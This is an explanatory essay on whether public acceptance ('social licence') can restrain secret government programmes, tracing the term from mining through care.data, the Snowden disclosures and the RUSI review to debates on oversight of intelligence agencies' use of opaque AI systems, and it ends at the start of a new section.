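# Social Licence and the Secret Use of Advanced AI by Governments

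## What social licence means, and who oversees secret agencies

Social licence is the continuing public acceptance that an organisation needs, beyond its legal authority, to keep doing something. People can withdraw that acceptance even while the activity remains legal. The term comes from business, where managers used it to distinguish a government permit from the acceptance of people living near a mine or mill. In the last decade or so, British writers on intelligence have applied it to spying. It is an awkward term for secret programmes, because people can't accept or reject a programme they have never heard of.

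Intelligence agencies and armed forces now use AI largely to process more material than their staff could read, hear or watch. Agencies use it to transcribe and translate intercepted speech, match faces and voices, look for unusual patterns in phone and internet records, and summarise documents for analysts. Armed forces use it to detect vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite images, steer drones, predict when equipment will fail, and find and rank targets, as the US military does with its Maven programme. Private firms supply much of this technology. Richard Moore, then chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said in a 2021 speech that the service could not do everything in-house and needed outside help with AI. Dan Lomas, who studies British intelligence, discussed the speech in *'More Open to Stay Secret'* (2021), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute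 (RUSI), a London defence think tank.

### Acceptance, law, legitimacy and popularity

*Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* (Vanclay, 2026) defines a social licence as the approval that affected people, local communities and other interested groups give to a project or organisation. Unlike legal authority, which a legislature or regulator grants on a known date in a document that a court can read, a social licence is not formally issued. Vanclay regards the phrase as a metaphor for something that communities grant over time and that a company cannot award itself. Vanclay adds that open protest shows the licence is missing, but the absence of protest does not show that anyone has granted it. This caution applies especially to secret work, where people may be silent only because they do not know what is being done.

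Legitimacy is harder to separate from social licence, because many writers use "social legitimacy" as a synonym for it. It helps to use "licence" for whether people accept an activity and "legitimacy" for whether the activity deserves acceptance, since the public can tolerate something unjust or reject something that has good reasons behind it. Popularity is how much people like an organisation. A well-liked organisation can still lack a licence for a particular scheme, as England's health service did in 2014.

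### From mining to management

Histories of the phrase "social licence" usually begin with Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. In *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, Cooney recalled introducing the idea at a World Bank conference in March 1997, and stressed that it came from the mining industry and not, as many people assume, from its opponents. His practical concern was that a company with a permit but no local support could face lawsuits and be unable to dig.

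Cooney did not coin the phrase. Vanclay found it in a doctoral thesis on education, a speech by a Shell director and a newspaper report about an Australian bank, all from 1996 or slightly earlier. A British inquiry into the future of the company had used "licence to operate" in much the same sense from 1993, and so had people in the chemical industry. Most of these early users mentioned the phrase in passing, as if their audience already knew it, which suggests that managers were already using it before mining made it famous.

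Two consultants, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, later turned the metaphor into a scale. At the bottom, a community withholds the licence or takes it back. People accept a project once they see it as legitimate, which for Thomson and Boutilier means that the company has respected the local rules of the game. They approve of it once they find the company credible, typically after formal negotiation over who will do what. At the top, they trust the company so much that they identify with the project and feel like co-owners. A company can therefore carry on with only grudging tolerance. But every level of the scale depends on the company dealing with people who know what it is doing.

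Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) later built a survey instrument for the licence and tested it in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States. They equated measuring the licence with measuring the social and political risks that a company's stakeholders pose to it. Critics object to this, since a company that thinks of acceptance as a risk will be tempted to manage opinion instead of changing the mine. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, argued that the idea had emerged as the industry's response to opposition, and called on companies to be less defensive towards the people around their mines. Similar suspicion dates from the phrase's early use. Vanclay reprints a 1996 investment column about a British utility that had signed up to the principle of maintaining "a strong social licence to operate", in which the columnist remarked on the utility's unusually long list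 of public relations advisers.

Lawyers and developers complain that campaigners misuse the idea of social licence. According to *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019), opponents of pipelines and mines use the phrase to block projects that have passed every lawful review, although it has no agreed meaning, and this threatens the rule of law. *The Social Licence to Operate* raises several questions that have no settled answer: whether the acceptance of neighbours or of distant campaigners counts, how widespread acceptance must be, and what a government should do once it has clearly lost that acceptance. These questions are even harder for an intelligence agency, since many of the people whose messages it collects live abroad and cannot vote in the agency's country.

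### A licence lost in public: care.data

England's care.data scheme shows the mechanism at work in a publicly known government programme. NHS England, which runs the health service there, planned to extract patients' records from family doctors' surgeries every month and pool them for planning and research. The law allowed this. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 empowered a new information centre to collect identifiable records, and doctors' contracts obliged them to hand over the data unless a patient opted out.

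Within weeks of the publicity campaign's launch, patients and doctors were objecting in large numbers. In February 2014 NHS England (2014) postponed the start of collection from April to the autumn, citing feedback from patients, doctors, their professional bodies and the patients' watchdog Healthwatch. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) traced the trouble partly to the leaflet that NHS England sent to households. The leaflet was easy to mistake for junk mail, came without an opt-out form, and set out the benefits of sharing without the risks, although the information centre acknowledged a small chance that someone could identify patients with rare diseases. The scheme also conflicted with what patients expected of family doctors, who owe them confidentiality. And because one official aim was economic growth, patients had reason to doubt that their records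 would serve the public good. The paper drew on earlier research into why people volunteer for medical studies and did not survey patients about care.data, so its explanation is well informed but not directly tested. Its general conclusion, that legal authority does not bring social acceptance, does not depend on these details.

NHS England closed care.data in July 2016. The ministerial statement *Review of health and care data security and consent* attributed the closure to a review by Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who had proposed a model of consent that went further than care.data's. Public objection therefore caused the delay directly and the closure indirectly. The statement also reported Caldicott's finding that people broadly trusted the health service with confidential data, so general trust had not been enough to sustain this scheme. The minister promised that the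 sharing of records would continue under another board, so the policy behind the programme survived its closure.

Patients and doctors could resist care.data because they knew about it and had ways to object. Patients received a leaflet, though a poor one, and could refuse. Vezyridis, in *Against false dichotomies in the politics and ethics of big data exploitations*, puts the number of opt-outs from the wider sharing of NHS patient data at 1.9 million. Doctors held the records and could legally argue against the scheme in the press. With a secret surveillance programme, the public gets no leaflet and cannot opt out, and staff who know about it risk prison if they object in public. If acceptance is to restrain such a programme, people must first learn of it, as the leaflet let them do with care.data, then object, and then make their objection have consequences for somebody.

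### What Snowden disclosed

The public learned about mass surveillance through a leak. In June 2013 journalists began to publish classified documents from Edward Snowden, who had worked for contractors of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. An early story was about a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of all calls in its systems, including calls within the United States. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Other documents described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails and other messages from American internet companies.

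About 58,000 of the documents related to GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, according to RUSI's *A Democratic Licence to Operate* (2015). Journalists used them to report that GCHQ was tapping the fibre-optic cables that carry much of the world's communications. Both agencies practised bulk collection, gathering large amounts of communications or data, mostly about people who were not suspects. With few exceptions, the British government would neither confirm nor deny any of this.

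### The "democratic licence"

Nick Clegg, then deputy prime minister, responded in March 2014 by asking RUSI to review British surveillance. RUSI's director general, Michael Clarke, chaired a panel of twelve. Three members had led intelligence agencies: Jonathan Evans at MI5, John Scarlett at MI6 and David Omand at GCHQ. The other members were a former senior police officer, a former minister, the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the historian Peter Hennessy, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, a professor of internet law, two people from the internet business and the investigative journalist Heather Brooke.

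The panel reported in July 2015 that it had seen no evidence that the government knowingly broke the law when it intercepted private communications. It found that the law was unclear and out of date, and that the public had little confidence in how the government used their data. It wanted the agencies to keep bulk collection, under more detailed warrants and stronger safeguards. Under its proposals, judges would authorise warrants for serious crime. Ministers would still sign those for national security, but a judge would review each one before it took effect, except in emergencies. The panel also proposed ten tests for any future law, including necessity, proportionality, effective oversight and keeping secret only what must be secret. Parliament passed a new surveillance law in 2016.

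The licence in the title was an argument about consent. The panel reasoned that for most of the twentieth century the agencies had worked under an implicit bargain, helped by the government not officially admitting that they existed. It thought Snowden had made that untenable, so the bargain now had to be explicit, and each generation would probably reconsider it. People living near a mine can judge the mine itself, but citizens cannot judge operations that must stay secret to work. Under the panel's approach, they instead consent to a set of rules and rely on overseers to check that the agencies follow them. The panel therefore asked for overseers who were highly visible to the public. It also recorded some unease in Britain over bulk collection but no strong popular outcry, so the public had not clearly threatened to withdraw the licence that the panel was offering to renew.

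Brooke signed the report and published her reservations the same day. In *Mass surveillance* (Brooke, 2015), she wrote that the panel could not judge whether bulk surveillance worked, because the underlying data was "available only to those with a stake in promoting its effectiveness". She compared this to letting a drug company keep its clinical trials secret. She also asked how the panel could endorse practices that the agencies had never admitted to. For example, she did not know whether they were using health records to build algorithms that predict future criminals. Some outsiders do see the secrets, which partly answers Brooke. Parliament's intelligence committee had looked at GCHQ's bulk interception and judged it valuable. But the committee relied mainly on what ministers and officials told it, so her objection becomes a question of how well an overseer can test what an agency tells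 it.

Since then the phrase has taken on some of the meaning that critics of mining disliked. Moore told his 2021 audience that MI6 must become "more open to stay secret", and Lomas, in the same RUSI commentary, welcomed the agencies' interviews, social media accounts and recruitment campaigns as support for their licence to operate. Such publicity can make an agency familiar without revealing what it does with people's data. *Trust without knowledge* (Hiscoke, Ward and Lomas, 2025) found that the British public's fairly high trust in the agencies is based on little knowledge of them.

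### Who checks on the public's behalf

Oversight bodies are institutions that check the agencies and have legal access to secrets. They take several forms, and most democracies combine them.

A parliamentary committee on intelligence consists of legislators who are allowed to see classified material. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee dates from 1994 and gained stronger powers in 2013. The prime minister nominates its members and Parliament appoints them. They question ministers and agency heads and publish reports with the secret passages removed, though a minister can veto a request for information. In the United States, each house of Congress has an intelligence committee, which also has a say over the agencies' budgets.

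Special courts give judges a role in overseeing secret agencies. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides in secret on government requests to carry out surveillance, and normally hears only the government's side. It approved the Verizon order. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who believe that an agency has spied on them unlawfully. Its weakness is that people must first suspect they were spied on. In June 2015 the tribunal ruled that GCHQ had kept an Egyptian rights group's communications for too long, then wrote to Amnesty International to say that the ruling concerned Amnesty instead. The RUSI panel was troubled by the mix-up, and more troubled that the breach had come to light through a lawsuit and not through the overseers responsible for finding such breaches.

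An inspector general audits and investigates a government department or agency from inside it, with some independence from its leadership. The CIA, the NSA and the Pentagon each have one. Inspectors general can read internal files and interview staff, and they report to both Congress and the head of the agency. They can recommend changes but not order them, and the president can dismiss them.

In the British system, a commissioner is usually a retired senior judge who inspects, from outside the agencies, how they have used their powers. When the RUSI panel reported, three commissioners covered interception, the intelligence services and covert police surveillance, and the panel wanted a single, better-resourced office to replace them. The Intelligence Services Commissioner had examined 318 of the 1,887 warrants and authorisations approved in 2013. Witnesses told the panel that the commissioners,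 who were used to weighing two sides of an argument, needed to become "inquisitive troublemakers" supported by technical staff. The interception commissioner's office did not check the code GCHQ used to filter bulk data and lacked the capacity to do so, although it had begun to discuss this with the agency. That code determined whose messages an analyst might read. When a machine-learning model does the filtering, the rule is not written in the code, so even an inspector who can read code will not find it there.

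## Arguments that public approval can or cannot limit secret programmes

Public acceptance can restrain a secret programme only through three links, which are exposure, public disapproval and consequences for the people responsible. Officials who expect all three may hold back before anyone outside knows about the programme, which is known as anticipatory restraint. Scholars disagree about how common such restraint is and about which of the three links is weakest.

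The idea that officials should look ahead in this way is old. Immanuel Kant tested a political principle by asking whether you could still act on it if everyone knew what you were doing and why. *Too Many Secrets?* (Bellaby, 2019) cites the political theorist Simone Chambers's view that every theory of deliberative democracy contains some version of this "publicity principle".

Some officials seem to consider the possibility of exposure. Deeks (2020), a law professor who later advised the National Security Council, wrote that officials who give reasons for secret decisions have several audiences in mind, including an imagined public that might some day find out. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart drew on interviews with more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff. Some of the officials spoke of "the threat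 of the green felt table", meaning the congressional hearing at which they might have to explain themselves. Zegart thinks this fear can stop a project before it starts, but to outsiders it looks like no oversight at all. Plans that officials drop for fear of exposure usually stay secret, so researchers have a skewed sample, made up mostly of programmes that this fear didn't stop.

### A worked example

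A simple inequality makes the argument easier to examine. Officials hold back when

p × d × S > B

where p is the chance of exposure, d is the chance that people disapprove once they know, S is the cost to those responsible if people do disapprove, and B is the programme's value to those same officials. The numbers that follow are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real programme.

Suppose B is 10, S is 100 and d is 0.5. The expected cost of going ahead is then 50 × p, which exceeds B when p is above 0.2. An official who puts the chance of exposure at 0.3 expects a cost of 15 and does not go ahead, while one who puts it at 0.1 expects a cost of 5 and does. The table starts from the first official's figures and halves each factor in turn.

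| Change | Expected cost | Value of programme | Exposure chance needed for restraint | Do officials hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.3) | 15 | 10 | above 0.2 | Yes |
| p falls to 0.15 | 7.5 | 10 | above 0.2 | No |
| d falls to 0.25 | 7.5 | 10 | above 0.4 | No |
| S falls to 50 | 7.5 | 10 | above 0.4 | No |
| B falls to 5 | 15 | 5 | above 0.1 | Yes |

Halving p, d or S has the same effect on the expected cost, so an official who wants to go ahead can rely on tighter secrecy (lower p), a more indifferent public (lower d) or weaker penalties (lower S). Because p can't rise above 1, officials will go ahead even when they are certain that the public will find out if d × S is no greater than B. With d at 0.5 and B at 10, that happens once S falls to 20. Greater transparency therefore does nothing by itself where the public doesn't mind or can't punish anyone. Heavy penalties can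 also fail to deter officials when exposure is unlikely. If the chance of exposure is one in a hundred, S has to be above 2,000 to outweigh the same benefit.

The model leaves out delay, officials' own values and legal duty. A programme may run for years before anyone reveals it, and by then the officials who approved it may have retired. If they give a penalty ten years away half the weight of an immediate one, S is in effect 50, and the chance of exposure must be above 0.4 to restrain them. Some officials would refuse to take part in torture even if nobody could ever find out, while others think a programme saves lives and would accept disgrace to keep it going. Many obey a statute simply because it is the law. An agency's restraint is therefore not in itself evidence that public opinion caused it.

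Officials can also change the four numbers by limiting how many people know, publicising their successes, or obtaining legal opinions in advance that protect them from prosecution.

### The case that the system works

Under George W. Bush, Jack Goldsmith ran the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on what the law allows. In *Power and Constraint*, Goldsmith (2012) argued that presidents after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had more power than any before them but were also more accountable, because congressional committees, government lawyers, courts and the press all limited them.

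Harvard Law School's *A Harmonious System of Mutual Frustration*, an article based partly on an interview with Goldsmith, describes several checks on Bush's counterterrorism policies. Journalists published reports on secret prisons although Bush's officials had asked them not to, and revealed that the government was wiretapping without warrants. Human rights lawyers won Supreme Court cases for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Inspectors general investigated and made government practices more visible, and military lawyers became more involved in operations. In early 2008 Goldsmith predicted that the next president would keep Bush's counterterrorism policies, largely because Bush had already revised many of them to satisfy Congress and the courts. Barack Obama, who had campaigned against those policies, did keep most of them. He ordered the secret prisons closed, but according to Goldsmith they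 had been nearly empty for two years.

All three links hold in this account, but the people who disapproved and imposed consequences were mostly judges, lawyers, reporters and legislators. Goldsmith's argument doesn't depend on most voters being angry, or even paying attention. If it is right, d is the chance that somebody with the power to obstruct the programme will object to it, which may be much higher than the chance that the general public will.

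The argument's main weakness is that Goldsmith's book came out in March 2012, fifteen months before newspapers published the first of Snowden's documents. Goldsmith told Harvard Law School that the country had struck a sensible balance, judging by the information the public had, and that it could change when it got new information. His judgement of the balance could not take account of programmes that were still secret. The reforms that followed Snowden's disclosures tested his prediction that the country could change.

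*An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, a review of Goldsmith's book, called his account rosy and said it discounted the harm done to victims of the policies. A review on the legal website Lawfare of a book by the journalist Charlie Savage, who had reported on how Obama's lawyers reached their decisions, concluded that law had seldom stopped a large national security initiative that the president thought important and that had a plausible legal argument behind it. On that reading, the watchers have more influence on how a president carries out an initiative than on whether it goes ahead.

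### Oversight that waits for complaints

A second hopeful argument, from political science, is that legislators may have an agency under control even when they seem idle. In the early 1980s many scholars took the small number of systematic reviews by Congress as a sign that it neglected its duty to oversee the executive. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that legislators had sensibly chosen another method. In "police patrol" oversight, the systematic kind, legislators go looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for citizens, interest groups or the press to complain, then step in. Fire alarms take less work for legislators, since other people do the watching, and they direct attention to the violations that voters care about.

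Patients and doctors raised the alarm over care.data. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, argued that oversight that depends on such alarms breaks down for intelligence because there are few outsiders to raise them. They interviewed Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who called intelligence "a black box" without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch nearly everything else the US government does. As a contrast, he cited poor conditions at Walter Reed, a US army hospital, which *Washington Post* reporters had exposed. Reporters can visit a hospital and talk to its patients, but people under secret surveillance seldom know about it, so they seldom complain.

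That leaves insiders, on whom Congress has relied, as it did when *The New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping in 2005. Grossman and Simon found this case sobering because legislators' own secrecy rules had prevented them from rousing the public. Closed hearings have some force, since legislators can shame an official in private. But Mike DeWine, a former senator, said that intelligence officials answered questions only if legislators knew the right ones to ask.

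Legislators also have little to gain from asking. Zegart points out that voters rarely care about intelligence, that interest groups in the field are weak, and that members can't tell their districts what they have done. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Only two of the 535 members of the 111th Congress (2009–2010) had ever worked for an intelligence agency. Grossman and Simon add that the committees with the fullest access to secrets did not control the agencies' money, while those that did usually lacked that access. So the sanction is weak even when someone raises the alarm. Fire-alarm oversight remains a good account of why Congress responds quickly to scandals, but it gives little reason to expect that Congress will find out about a secret programme before a scandal.

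### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

The public can more easily challenge a secret if it knows that the secret exists. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) extended to government a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn for disputes between private parties, such as buyers and sellers. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are withholding something but don't know what it contains. It is deep if outsiders don't know that there is anything to ask about. People who know that an agency is withholding photographs of prisoner abuse can sue or campaign for their release, or vote against the government, but they can do none of this if they don't know that the photographs exist. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) applied the point to freedom of information law, since nobody can request a document without some idea that it exists.

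Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, and measures it by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. His example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the CIA's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret is safe, partly because the CIA's people share training and an outlook that favour secrecy. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers learn of it, the secret may quickly become less safe, because their job is to uphold the law and the law forbids the plot. They will probably object, and if that fails they may take the matter to other officials.

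This helps to explain where p comes from. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person who knows of a programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance of exposure over ten years is about 63%. If 100 people know, it is under 10%, below the 20% needed for restraint in the worked example. The best reply to a pessimist about deep secrets is that large programmes need many people. Even Michael Glennon, a law professor otherwise sceptical about accountability, remarks that "Big groups keep big secrets poorly." This reply is weaker if software does the work of analysts, because an agency then needs to let fewer people in.

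How deep a secret is also depends on how generally one describes it. Before 2013 the public knew that the NSA intercepted communications, but hardly anyone outside the government knew that it collected the phone records of ordinary Americans. Similarly, an agency can disclose that it uses AI without revealing which decisions depend on it. A government could claim public acceptance for using AI in general, but it could not honestly extend that claim to the uses it kept secret.

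Pozen proposes making deep secrets shallower. Officials would disclose that a kind of programme exists and describe it in general terms, without revealing the operations. They would also tell Congress more and inform a wider range of officials. An agency may object that even a general disclosure can warn an adversary. That is sometimes true, but it is a narrower claim than the one agencies make when they refuse to confirm anything, and an overseer could test it case by case.

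### When voters elect the critic and the policy stays

Glennon (2014), in *National Security and Double Government*, thinks the problem is less whether secret programmes are exposed than what happens afterwards. He draws on Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist who divided British government into "dignified" and "efficient" parts. The monarchy and the House of Lords impressed the public and gave it something to obey, while the cabinet and the House of Commons made the decisions. In US national security, Glennon argues, the president, Congress and the courts have become the dignified part. The efficient part is a network of several hundred officials at the top of the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies, whom he calls Trumanites, after President Truman. He thinks these officials respond to incentives and did not conspire to take power, and that the public defers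 to them because it believes the elected institutions are in charge.

Glennon's main evidence is the continuity between Bush and Obama, which Goldsmith had predicted. Voters elected Obama after he had attacked Bush's policies, but he kept Guantánamo open, continued broad NSA surveillance and authorised six times as many covert drone strikes in Pakistan as Bush had. Many senior officials also stayed on. The public had, to some degree, learned of Bush's policies and disapproved of them, and an election is the strongest sanction voters have. Glennon argues that the election made little difference because judicial review was "negligible", congressional oversight "dysfunctional" and presidential control "nominal".

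Goldsmith and Glennon are both explaining why security policy changed little from Bush to Obama, and either theory could account for it. Policies would survive a change of president if courts, Congress and the press had already moderated them, or if no outsider could change them. Reason, a libertarian magazine, described Goldsmith as preferring a third explanation, that the threats stayed the same and so did the right response. The details favour neither side completely. Glennon concedes that Obama ended torture, and he quotes the CIA's former acting general counsel, who named the interrogation programme as the notable exception to continuity. But Glennon also lists an NSA programme for mapping Americans' social connections that began after Bush left office, so the agency was still expanding in secret when Goldsmith thought it was well watched.

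Glennon goes too far in treating the president as a bystander. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, published by the University of Virginia's law school, points to policies on Iran, Israel and Cuba that the White House led. The Cato Institute's *National Security and the Image of Public Harmony* reports Glennon's later view that the appearance of harmony between elected officials and the security bureaucracy collapsed in the Trump years. His theory that presidents merely lend their prestige to the officials beneath them fits that period poorly.

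The remaining point is about who bears the penalty, S. Voters can punish presidents and legislators, but the officials who design a secret programme don't stand for election, and many of them serve under both parties. Unless they risk dismissal, prosecution or a ruined reputation, S may be close to zero for these officials, who know most about the programme.

### Courts, legislatures and leakers

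*Secrets and Leaks* (2013), by the political theorist Rahul Sagar, considers who with access to the secrets could act for the public, and finds a fault in each candidate. Judges usually lack the knowledge to challenge an official who says that disclosure would endanger the country, so they defer. Legislators on intelligence committees can see more, but they must keep it secret, so the public can't tell whether they are challenging the president or protecting him. Leakers do break the secrecy, and Sagar concluded that democracies end up depending on them. But leakers are unelected and choose what to release, and the public may never learn who they are or what they wanted. Sagar would excuse a leaker who has clear evidence of serious wrongdoing, takes care to limit the damage and is prepared to be named, though few people will agree to be named if it means prison.

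American experience supports much of this. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the law behind much of the NSA's surveillance of foreigners because the journalists, lawyers and human rights advocates who brought it could not show that the surveillance had harmed them. This was very hard to show because the surveillance was secret. A year earlier the same court had ruled against the government over a tracking device that police had fixed to a suspect's car. The defendant knew about the device because prosecutors had used it against him. Glennon notes that Obama's officials used the Espionage Act of 1917 against leakers eight times in his first term, compared with three times in the previous ninety-two years.

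Bellaby makes the related argument that once politicians are inside the "circle of secrecy", they are cut off from the public scrutiny that is supposed to keep them honest, and they absorb the agencies' habit of putting security first. Bellaby would give the decision to an independent body of experts and representatives of society. Agencies would have to justify keeping a secret, rather than outsiders having to argue for its release, and would have to find and inform people who had unknowingly been caught up in an operation. But the body's members would also have to keep secrets, so Sagar's doubt about legislators would apply to them too.

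Sagar's critics can fairly reply that checks work in combination. If a court, a committee and a leaker each had an independent one-in-ten chance of exposing a programme, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 27%. In the worked example that is enough for restraint, though none of the three would be enough alone. The checks can also help each other, as when a leaked document gives a plaintiff the proof of harm that a court demands. But the calculation assumes that the three are independent. In practice the same classification system controls what all of them can see, and an agency that misleads its committee may well mislead its court too.

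### Reassurance, and the public as a judge

Some critics also object to what officials do to win public acceptance. Like a mining company, an agency may find it easier to manage opinion than to change what it does. In terms of the inequality, good publicity lowers d without changing the programme.

Goldsmith supplies some of the best evidence for this objection, though he means it as praise. He told Harvard Law School's readers that the resistance to Bush's policies had "essentially blessed them", which made them hard for Obama to abandon. Zeisberg's (2012) *Review of Jack Goldsmith, Power and Constraint* identifies the same theme, that criticism and agreement between the parties help to legitimate security policies. Obama's warnings about terrorism were more believable because he had been a critic himself. A programme can thus come out of a scandal stronger, with a statute behind it and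 a former opponent defending it. If officials foresee that, they may regard exposure as a temporary setback. Glennon's theory predicts the same result, since he holds that the visible institutions exist partly to win deference for decisions that other people make.

The best reply is that a social licence is supposed to be acceptance won through real change, so it would be odd to complain that the public accepted a programme after courts had limited it. The objection therefore has to be settled case by case, by comparing what an agency did before and after, including whether it stopped collecting some data, deleted it or had to get permission to search it. Goldsmith doesn't treat the matter as closed, either. His system, if it works, depends on critics who aren't reassured, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Power and Constraint* (2012), he called it healthy that those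 who were still alarmed kept suing, requesting records and running campaigns.

The opposite objection is that the public is a bad judge of which secrets a country needs. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, said that a government that did what the people wanted would "go wrong every time". Glennon cites polls that seem to support Acheson. In 2007 a third of Americans believed that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in the attacks of 2001, and in 2010, 71% believed that Iran already had nuclear weapons. Grossman and Simon observe that the public also sees a biased sample, because it never hears about the biggest intelligence successes. A programme that fails only once may be known only for that failure. Goldsmith accepts that accountability can burden justified actions and lead to harmful disclosures. A review for the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, went further,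 doubting that the United States had ever really weighed the harms and benefits of letting the press publish secrets and calling for the question to be reopened.

The argument that the public knows too little to judge secret programmes has some force for operations, since the public shouldn't vote on which phone to tap. But people who know little geography can still decide whether they want the government to keep records of their calls. Glennon himself uses the polls to explain why the public defers to officials, and he thinks that only a better-informed electorate could restore accountability. Insiders with access to secrets also make mistakes. Grossman and Simon point out that Congress paid little attention to the doubtful evidence that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa until after the Iraqi army's defeat. The RUSI panel's answer, that the public should consent to the rules and overseers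 should check the operations, is reasonable. But it requires the public to know what kinds of activity there are, which rules out deep secrets in Pozen's sense.

### The double black box

AI makes that division of labour harder. Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025) is about the use of AI inside national security agencies, and Deeks explains the title in a podcast of the same name (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025). The outer box is ordinary government secrecy. What it hides depends on a person's position, since an official with clearance for nuclear secrets may know nothing about a counterterrorism operation. The inner box is the AI system. A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs through a great many numerical settings acquired in training, and even its designers often can't explain why it produced a particular result. Someone with access to the secret programme may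 therefore still be unable to find out why the system picked out one man in a drone video and not another.

Deeks judges government conduct by whether officials act lawfully, act competently, give reasons for their decisions and answer for the results. Deeks chose these four values because people who disagree about whether the government should have a certain weapon may still agree on how it should decide. The double black box makes all four harder to uphold. A government lawyer may be unable to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that AI contributed to an intelligence report, or how much autonomy a weapon had when it killed civilians, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks is particularly worried about autonomous cyber operations, because machines could escalate an exchange of attacks into a conflict before Congress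 could consider it.

Secret AI programmes may be harder to expose. Snowden could give reporters a court order and internal documents that described what the surveillance programmes he exposed did. An insider troubled by an AI programme might have no comparable evidence to hand over, because no document states the rule by which the model selects people. Officials are also harder to sanction, since they can say that they relied on a system nobody fully understood.

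The discretion programmers have in turning rules into software also weakens the idea that the public can consent to rules. Deeks described an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that would enforce a speed limit, using real driving data. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same drivers. The programmers had to decide, for instance, whether three seconds over the limit counted and whether two offences a few miles apart were one violation. If a speed limit leaves that much open, citizens can learn rather little about what a system will do from a published rule that surveillance must be "proportionate".

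Some specialists doubt that the inner box is new. The Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that the law professor Martin Lederman asked whether an accurate AI system would differ in kind from the secret methods that agencies already use. Rozenshtein similarly said on the podcast that people also give false explanations for their own decisions, sometimes without knowing it. Deeks answered that Congress can summon a cabinet secretary and keep asking questions until the answers make sense. An AI system can produce an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with its actual reason. Overseers may be able to do without explanations, however, if they can measure errors. If a system for finding missile sites is right 95% of the time, they may not need to know how it works, because someone can later confirm what it finds. Measuring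 errors works much less well for a prediction that someone will become a terrorist, because if the agency acts on the prediction, nobody may ever learn whether it was true.

Deeks's main remedy is a statute modelled on covert action law, which requires the president to approve operations personally and inform Congress. For high-risk uses of AI, the president would sign off after hearing from several agencies and their lawyers, then notify Congress. Deeks would also ban AI from nuclear command and control, create a joint congressional committee on AI and set up an expert oversight board. She asks the executive for "radical transparency" about its purposes, testing and compliance with international law. These measures would not directly make AI systems less opaque, but Deeks told Rozenshtein that they could do so indirectly, because officials who know that Congress will ask why a system chose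 a target have a reason to buy systems whose choices can be at least partly explained. Congress could also withhold money for a system until it reached a set level of accuracy.

Writing for the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, Patel (2025) reviews these proposals in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and agrees with their diagnosis. Her strongest criticism is that a duty to notify suits separate actions, such as a raid or a covert operation, while an AI system that supports commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to decide which of its many outputs count as events worth reporting. Patel also asks whether legislators would have the expertise to understand what they received, and expects that agencies might answer a call for transparency with boilerplate. She doubts that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance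 Court would demand a system's training data and error rates unless Congress told it to.

Deeks also looked beyond the usual institutions to allies, technology companies, journalists and whistleblowers. An ally that shares weapons or intelligence can sometimes learn about secret systems, and might refuse to cooperate with one it thought unlawful. Patel thinks companies are unlikely to restrain their government customers, since many of them lobby for more national security AI and against regulation. By the September 2025 panel, Deeks had become more pessimistic about companies too. Lederman thought that government lawyers could no longer act as a check, because intelligence officials now had to give the president what he wanted or lose their jobs. If so, Glennon was wrong about who holds the power, though the public is no better off. Rozenshtein warned that a president could use AI to monitor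 whether staff throughout the executive branch were following his priorities. Such monitoring could also make leaks rarer, and most of the exposure of secret programmes in this literature has come from leaks.

The book assumes that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match a capable person at nearly any mental task) is not imminent. When Rozenshtein questioned this on the podcast, Deeks replied that if the assumption was wrong, the problem would probably be the same but larger, with more power for the agencies that controlled such systems and less for Congress and the courts.

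Patel is more hopeful about requiring agencies to publish than about asking them to. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year, and Patel suggests that they publish unclassified summaries of the lists. That would turn some deep secrets into shallow ones, as Pozen recommends. Congress set a precedent in 2015, two years after Snowden's disclosures, when it required the government to review the surveillance court's important rulings for release. The published versions have blacked-out passages, but they have let outsiders see how certain surveillance programmes work and whether the agencies kept to the court's orders.

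## Before and after Snowden in the United States

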